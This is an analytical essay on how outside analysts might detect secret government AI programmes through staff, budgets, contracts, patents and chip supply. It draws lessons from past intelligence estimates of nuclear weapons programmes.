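To trace staff, an analyst takes an author list from a few years ago and looks up what each person does now. The analyst then removes everyone with a new job or an obvious reason to have stopped publishing, and studies who is left.

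The 2017 catalogue included an AGI project at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's main defence research agency. By 2020 the project's leader had left, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found no recent activity, so they classed it as inactive. They were probably right, but they would also have found no activity if the project had become secret.

When an AGI project ends, it is usually easy to find an ordinary explanation for where its researchers went. Fitzgerald and colleagues used LinkedIn and university web pages to trace five academics whose AGI projects had ended. One had retired, and the other four had moved to companies, another university or a different AGI project.

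The method works better in a small specialism than in a large field. Suppose 15% of researchers stop publishing each year for ordinary reasons. That would be 3,000 of 20,000 conference authors, and nobody would notice if a secret programme hired 100 more. In a group of 200 experts in training very large models, it would be 30 people, varying randomly by about five in either direction. If 50 of them stopped in one year, that would be a reason to find out where they had gone.

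A government that used a company's engineers would avoid even this, because the engineers would stay on the company's payroll and their online profiles wouldn't change.

MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports that a wave of senior leaders and technical staff left the Pentagon's AI office after the second Trump administration began. The departures are slight evidence against a large build-up of talent there, though some of them may have gone to classified work elsewhere.

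An analyst could look for hidden AI work by collecting job advertisements that ask for both a security clearance and experience with large AI models. Most will be for routine work, such as running a company's model on a classified network. Several contractors may also advertise the same post while competing for one contract, which makes demand look larger than it is. An advertisement for someone who has trained a model from scratch on thousands of chips would be more informative, but a careful employer would recruit that person privately.

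Staff may also disclose a programme themselves. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments protect and pay insiders who report AI work that breaks an international agreement. It cites as a precedent a US scheme for reporting financial misconduct, which awarded $83 million after three people exposed the misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch. Without an agreement, though, a secret programme may be legal, and an engineer with a security clearance who revealed it would risk prosecution and get no reward. Keeping the team small also reduces the chance that anyone talks.

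### Budgets

The US government publishes one yearly total for national intelligence and another for military intelligence, without dividing either by programme. Together they come to about $100 billion. A sum like the $780 million estimated for GPT-4's hardware could go unnoticed amid the ordinary change from one year to the next. A crash programme would be noticeable only if it cost many billions, and even then the totals wouldn't show what the money was for.

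Leaked budgets are far more detailed. The Snowden documents, for example, gave both a cost and a technical goal for the NSA's quantum research. But they describe one set of agencies more than ten years ago, and analysts can't count on further leaks.

Named lines in defence budgets are easy to misread. The Pentagon's request for the 2026 fiscal year was the first with a separate line for autonomy and AI, worth $13.4 billion. Plotted over time, that line would jump from zero, although much of the money was presumably listed under other headings before. According to MeriTalk, the line covered drones, ground vehicles, vessels and supporting software, and only $200 million of it was specifically for AI and automation.

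Defense News' *Pentagon CTO says Defense Innovation Unit will remain independent* (2025) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said private industry was putting $300 billion a year into AI. The $200 million is less than a thousandth of that, and about a quarter of the estimated hardware cost of GPT-4. This fits the view that the Pentagon mostly buys AI from companies, but it doesn't rule out a secret project, because officials can put the funding in the classified part of the budget or under a vague heading.

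An ordinary budget cut can make money disappear from public documents, and that may look even more suspicious than money that appears in them. One directorate of the Pentagon's AI office had a budget of more than $340 million for the 2024 fiscal year. In 2025 the directorate was gone from the office's website, and the future of its staff and projects was uncertain. MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget* gives the official explanation that the office abolished the directorate to save money, and nothing suggests that this is untrue.

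Governments can also look for hidden AI work in bank records. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware and that officials compare these with customs records. A secret programme could avoid this by buying through shell companies, and outside forecasters don't have access to bank records.

### Contracts

Many governments publish notices when they invite bids or choose a supplier. An analyst searches these notices for AI terms, reads the results to remove irrelevant ones, and records the buyer, supplier, price and purpose of each. This shows what an organisation buys openly. It may also reveal something the organisation wants to hide, for example if someone has to advertise for cooling equipment for a secret data centre.

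A contract's price is a poor guide to its purpose. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services an order worth $821 million, slightly more than the estimated hardware cost of GPT-4. A search for very large AI contracts would find this order, but ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes it as integration work on a military data platform, including cybersecurity and a service desk, none of which involves training a frontier model.

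For China, purchase notices are among the few documents outsiders can get. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has used contracts to study the Chinese military's AI purchases. This method works better for studying ordinary equipment than for detecting a secret lead, because the military decides which notices to publish. A sample could include hundreds of drones and translation programs and still omit the one project that would change a timeline. Chinese officials might also publish fewer notices once they know foreigners are reading them, and an analyst could mistake this for a fall in spending or a move to secret work.

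American notices have the same limit. The Intercept obtained the Pentagon's AI contracts only by suing, and large parts of them were still redacted.

### Secret patents

In the United States, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. While the order lasts, the inventor can't get the patent or disclose the invention. Officials have to renew these secrecy orders every year, and the government counts them:

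total this year = total last year + new orders − withdrawn orders

New secrecy orders, especially those on inventions that private inventors made without government money, are a better guide to recent research than the total number in force, which consists mostly of old orders. The total can rise faster even when officials find fewer new inventions to hide. If they issue 100 orders and withdraw 80 in one year, the total rises by 20. If they issue only 60 the next year but withdraw 10, it rises by 50.

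Even a sharp rise in new patent secrecy orders would reveal very little about AI, because the yearly count doesn't show what the inventions are. They could as easily concern radar or encryption as machine learning. A flat count is also almost no evidence against a secret programme, since secret AI research may never lead to a patent application. Getting a patent normally requires publishing the invention, so a company that wants to hide a training method can choose not to apply, and a classified laboratory has little use for a commercial monopoly.

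### When "super intelligence" means ordinary AI

Most of these searches depend on keywords, the most important of which has been "artificial intelligence" or "AI". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead.

*What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order's new term, "superintelligence", covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. Software that predicts when a truck will need repairs could qualify. Researchers have long used the word differently. Fitzgerald and colleagues, for instance, define it as AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence.

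Simkins (2026), in *A 'super' rebrand*, reports that the Navy immediately required the term in official correspondence, public websites, wargame documents and reports to Congress. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said its mission was to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence". The office's programmes continue as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), but someone who had missed the September order might take the new name and stated mission as signs of a secret breakthrough.

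A text search for "super intelligence" in military documents now returns routine projects, though it might once have found a few unusually ambitious ones. The Navy, for example, has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts for arranging the systems inside its planned SSN(X) attack submarine.

The change should also make new federal documents that mention "artificial intelligence" much rarer, even if agencies buy as much AI as before. An analyst who searched only for the old term could repeat Flerov's reasoning and wrongly conclude that the work had become secret. The Pentagon office has also moved its main website to a new address, so some old pages may seem to have disappeared.

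An analyst who wants a consistent series has to search for both the old and new terms and remove the duplicates, because the order doesn't require changes to older contracts, and statutes keep the old wording until Congress amends them. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence" And Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026) predicts that the new term will spread to solicitations and other procurement papers. Both terms will be in use for some time, and *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* (2026) reports that the National Institutes of Health has warned its readers that both sometimes appear on the same website. The series may break again later, because the order also started work on a new legal definition, which could be wider or narrower if Congress adopts it.

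Someone looking for a secret frontier model would do better to leave out both terms and search for what a large training run needs, such as thousands of AI chips, fast networking between them and liquid cooling.

### Signs with a common cause

Suppose an analyst notices that an AI company has won a classified contract and is advertising for engineers with clearances, that some of its researchers have stopped publishing, and that the defence budget has a new line for the kind of work it does. Each sign alone has a likelihood ratio (R) of 2. Multiplying the four ratios gives 16, which would raise a 5% probability of a secret programme to 46%.

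But one ordinary contract to adapt the company's model for a classified network could produce all four signs. Once the analyst knows about the contract, the advertisements are no surprise. Their likelihood ratio has to take the contract as given:

R(ads | contract) = P(ads | contract, secret programme) / P(ads | contract, no secret programme)

If a company with such a contract would advertise for cleared staff 95% of the time when there is a secret programme and 90% of the time when there isn't, this ratio is about 1.06. The table uses an assumed ratio of 1.06 for each of the other two signs once the contract is known.

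| Evidence | Combined R | A 5% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The contract alone | 2 | 9.5% |
| All four signs, with one ordinary contract able to explain them | 2.4 | 11% |
| All four signs, with unrelated ordinary causes | 16 | 46% |

An analyst can group the signs of hidden work by their most likely ordinary cause, give the strongest sign in each group almost full weight and the others very little, and multiply results only between groups. Five newspaper articles that rely on the same unnamed official belong in one group and count as roughly one article.

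A failed search is weaker evidence that no programme exists when the records searched share the same gaps. Wasil and colleagues describe combining imperfect detection methods as a "Swiss cheese" model, in which the strengths of some methods cover the holes in others. Documents tend to have the same holes, because a single security office can classify the contract, stop the papers and tell staff to keep their jobs off LinkedIn. If four kinds of record each had an independent 20% chance of revealing a programme, searching all four would find it 59% of the time, and finding nothing would lower a 5% probability that it exists to 2.1%. If one office controlled all four, the chance of finding the programme might be little better than 20%, and finding nothing would lower the probability only to about 4%.

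Evidence of a different kind therefore adds more than another set of documents would. The Soviet government had Flerov's observation that papers were missing from physics journals, and it had reports from its own spies. These could be misleading for different reasons. An ordinary wartime interruption might have explained the missing papers, but it wouldn't have led Soviet agents in the West to report a bomb project.

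## How accurate estimates of secret programmes have been

Nobody can measure how often searches find secret AI programmes, because the ones they miss stay secret. The record is better for nuclear weapons and missiles, because governments spent decades estimating one another's secret programmes and in many cases the facts later became public.

### The Soviet bomb

In October 1946 US intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. The first Soviet test was on 29 August 1949, only a few months before that range began. The analysts' estimates became less accurate over the next three years of study. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) gives the successive dates.

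| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950–53 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The last row dates from five days before the test. According to the National Security Archive, analysts repeated the mid-1953 estimate after the test, three days before President Truman announced it. Other predictions were less accurate. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* notes that Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years to build a bomb, and that Truman thought they never would.

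Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers who had worked on intelligence for the Manhattan Project. They had hoped to follow Soviet research through published papers, but there were almost none, so they turned to the supply of uranium ore, which they thought they could measure. The United States had access to ore containing 50% uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2%. The Americans and British had also taken control of the good foreign sources. The analysts concluded that a shortage of ore would hold the Soviet programme back, whatever else it had. But their figures came from prewar geological surveys, and by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts didn't know about.

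The analysts had a strong hint that the ore figures were wrong. A chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union, and by January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Such calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore, and there was no non-nuclear use for so much of it. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. In June 1947 the analysts accepted that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but they dismissed the idea because the known ore couldn't supply them, even though the ore figures were older and weaker evidence than the calcium shipments.

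In a July 1949 status report, which the National Security Archive holds, US intelligence analysts noted that the Soviets seemed to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium. They explained this away by suggesting that the Soviets had perhaps built it before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* shows that the analysts had also heard that the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. Even if that was true, it described the programme two years before the first Soviet test, in August 1949.

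Steury thinks the analysts went wrong by using the American project as a timetable. The Soviet Union had captured German scientists, spies in the American project and the certain knowledge that a bomb could work, none of which the Americans had had at the same stage. According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton prefers an organisational explanation. Groves's wartime effort to track the German bomb was highly centralised and succeeded, while the later effort against the Soviet Union was scattered. The two explanations are compatible. Inattention probably contributed too, since the responsible office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

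### Hidden sites in Iraq and Iran

Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, yet Iraq still came close to building a nuclear weapon. The mistake was mainly to assume that a country whose declared sites were in order had no others, rather than to get a date wrong. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that inspections of this older kind concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

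Governments then strengthened the system, partly by making it easier for inspectors to investigate suspicious places that a country hadn't declared. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest version, though there may be violations that nobody has discovered yet.

Iran's nuclear weapons programme, the Amad Plan, shows how much can stay hidden even when outsiders know that a programme exists. *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure* (Albright and Burkhard, 2021) lists 20 main sites. Western intelligence and the IAEA did not know that nine of them existed until after the seizure of Iran's nuclear archive in early 2018. Iran had wound the programme down around 2003, so those nine stayed secret for some 15 years after that. At seven others, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, outsiders knew the location and some of the work, but the archive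 revealed much more.

The search had therefore found at most 11 of the 20 sites, or 55%. But outsiders need to find only one of a programme's sites to learn that it exists. If a programme had three sites, each with an independent 55% chance of being found, the chance that all three would stay hidden is about 9%. Outsiders are therefore more likely to learn that a large programme exists than to judge its size correctly. An AI project that fits into one data centre would avoid the added risk of discovery that comes from having several sites.

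One country's sites don't show how long secret facilities usually go undetected. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* gives construction and operating dates for 253 plants and marks those that a government may have built in secret. Adding the date when foreign governments first identified each marked plant would give a distribution of how long they went undetected, but nobody seems to have published one.

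### Weapons that weren't there

The "missile gap" was an error in the opposite direction. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, US intelligence forecast that the Soviets might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, well ahead of the United States. It based this on some test flights and on assumptions about how quickly Soviet factories could build missiles. American satellite photographs, taken from 1960 onwards, showed that the Soviets had deployed only a handful.

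The analysts had estimated what the Soviet Union could build and treated that as a guide to what it would build. This practice predated the missiles. CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes a series of "worst case" estimates from 1946 to 1952 of the Soviet ability to attack the West. The danger date was usually set one and a half to two years in the future, and it kept moving later as the years passed.

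Politics may have contributed too. An economic study compared US reports on the size of the Soviet nuclear arsenal with later, more reliable figures, and found that more hawkish presidents received reports with a stronger upward bias. The study attributes this to analysts shading their reports towards what the president already believed because they worried about their careers.

The best-known overestimate is from 2002, when US intelligence concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of the nuclear evidence was that Iraq had tried to import aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Documents at the Wilson Center show that Energy Department experts, who knew enrichment technology well, thought the tubes' design suited conventional rockets better. A country that wants rockets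 will buy such tubes whether or not it has a nuclear programme, so the tubes had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and were very weak evidence of a nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

Iraq's own conduct made the mistake easier to make. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German intelligence, suggests that Iraq deliberately kept others unsure about its weapons programmes to deter Iran. Iraq had also deceived inspectors before 1991, so analysts had good reason to doubt a later clean result. Analysts probably overcorrected for the earlier miss.

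### How often estimates are wrong

Four famous errors, two in each direction, don't give an error rate. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published the first well-known attempt to count such errors in 2014, as *Misestimation*. An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. The main causes were political, although culture and the way agencies work also mattered. Koch's 2010 profile of Montgomery, *Weapons grade*, reports nine overestimates among the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

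Writing for Good Authority, Alex Bollfrass compares American, British and German estimates from the Cold War. He calculates that the American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while half of the German ones were wrong. Among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates.

Some of this disagreement comes from what each scholar counted. Montgomery gave each country a verdict, whereas Bollfrass's percentages are for individual estimates. If analysts wrote 20 estimates of one country's programme, and two were too high and the rest were right, they would be 90% accurate by Bollfrass's method, but the country could still count as an overestimate by Montgomery's. The choice of countries also matters, because Montgomery looked only at states suspected of wanting the bomb, which leaves out the many that analysts correctly did not suspect.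 Bollfrass's wider research includes Argentina, which probably never intended to build a bomb.

Views on whether an estimate was too high can also change. In the early 2000s US analysts claimed that North Korea had a developed programme to enrich uranium, which Montgomery thought dubious in 2010. That November North Korea showed a visiting American scientist what looked like a modern enrichment plant. The analysts may still have been wrong about how far the work had got in 2002, but their claim no longer looks like a clear overestimate.

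A third study examined close to 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions, made between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80% of those it could test were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s, apparently because the agencies learned from their early failures, a kind of practice nobody has had with secret AI programmes.

A high accuracy rate is weak evidence of an ability to find something rare. Suppose five of 100 countries have a secret programme. An analyst who always answers "no programme" is right 95% of the time and misses all five. An analyst of AI could likewise build a high accuracy rate by correctly reporting that nothing is hidden, but this would not show that they could detect hidden work.

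British estimates of India's nuclear programme erred in both directions. In July 1965 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which drew up Britain's main assessments, wrote that India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, which overstated its ability. In 1969 it predicted that India wouldn't develop a nuclear capability within five years. That was literally correct but almost useless to anyone who relied on it, because India tested a device after five years and four months. Later in 1969 the committee promised at least six months' warning of a test, except perhaps of a small demonstration, but no warning came. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* also found that more information about a country's intentions didn't in itself make the estimates more accurate.

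### From uranium to chips

The 1949 case applies most directly to AI, because counting AI chips works much like accounting for uranium ore. Both methods estimate a secret programme's maximum size from the supply of something it needs. The chip figures are better than the ore figures were, because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, which can't be mined like ore. But the Soviet Union got round the limit by learning to use low-grade ore, and a team that finds a more efficient training method likewise needs fewer chips than outsiders assume. If other evidence suggests that a hidden programme is bigger than the chip count allows, analysts should check the count before rejecting the evidence.

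Nuclear work is easier to recognise than AI work because it needs materials with few civilian uses, and inspectors have decades of experience looking for them. AI runs on commercial chips in ordinary data centres, so nearly all the physical evidence is ambiguous, as Iraq's aluminium tubes were. Much of the progress is also in software, and a better algorithm leaves no physical evidence comparable to a shipment of calcium.

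Good Authority reports that Bollfrass found estimates less accurate for larger and more complex programmes, and for those that relied heavily on imports. The second result surprised him, because international purchases ought to be easier to follow. British and American intelligence watched Abdul Qadeer Khan begin his career by importing equipment for Pakistan, yet they still underestimated Pakistan's progress. China's AI programmes depend on imported and smuggled chips, so the amount of trade data shouldn't make anyone too confident in estimates of those programmes.

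Inspections helped analysts estimate secret programmes, even when inspectors only checked the accounts of open sites, because their presence made secret work harder to hide. No international body inspects AI data centres this way. Formal commitments also helped, because analysts learned a good deal from the restrictions a government refused to accept. Few such agreements exist for AI.

Frontier AI is still hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much power. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to spread a large training run over several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, which may make it easier to hide. However, Iran's example suggests that when a programme has many sites, someone is more likely to find at least one.

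The argument about DeepSeek in early 2025 shows how hard it is to settle an estimate in AI. The Chinese company had reported using about two thousand Nvidia chips to train its V3 model, which performed close to the best American ones. Some outsiders put its total holdings at tens of thousands. The figures could both be right, because the first covers a single training run and the second covers everything the company owned or could use, including chips for experiments and for serving customers. Many people nevertheless treated them as rival answers to one question. A company can release an excellent model without showing how many chips it has, so a release may not settle the matter as the Soviet test did when it immediately proved the American estimate wrong.

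### Giving a range

Given these cases, an analyst should report hidden AI capability as a range rather than a single figure, and say what would make each end wrong.

The upper end of the range can be the largest programme that the available methods could miss. The US National Academies have made rough estimates of this kind for undeclared nuclear weapons and materials. Koopmanschap and Barten leave a million AI chips unaccounted for, and adding another million for error in the world total would give an upper end of two million. That would still be too low if a company lent a government some of its own chips. The lower end is zero, because all the missing chips could have ordinary owners.

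Ranges also need to be wider than seems necessary. An estimate from July 1948 put the most probable date for a Soviet bomb 60 months away, but the test came after 14. A range from a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate would have started at 15 months and just missed. The estimate of 24 August 1949 was even worse, putting the bomb almost four years away just five days before the test. Making every range wide enough for such cases would be excessive, but they show that even a careful estimate can be badly wrong.

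*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that national security officials judge uncertainty with the same biases as the general public, despite their strong incentives to be accurate. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance, and the same training would add little time to any survey or panel on secret AI work.

A timeline's range has to include hidden programmes that delay the date as well as those that bring it forward. The table includes both, using invented probabilities and the rule that the median moves by roughly the probability of a programme times the number of years it would shift the date.

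| What the hidden programme does | Probability | Effect on the median date when the AI first exists |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters, or there isn't one | 80% | None |
| Leads public work by one year | 8% | 0.08 years earlier |
| Leads public work by five years | 2% | 0.10 years earlier |
| Stays behind and slows public work by one year | 10% | 0.10 years later |

The net effect is 0.08 years, or about four weeks earlier. Reporting only the most likely case would suggest that secrecy makes no difference, while reporting only the worst case would suggest a difference of five years. Showing the whole table lets readers who disagree with a probability change it and recalculate the total.
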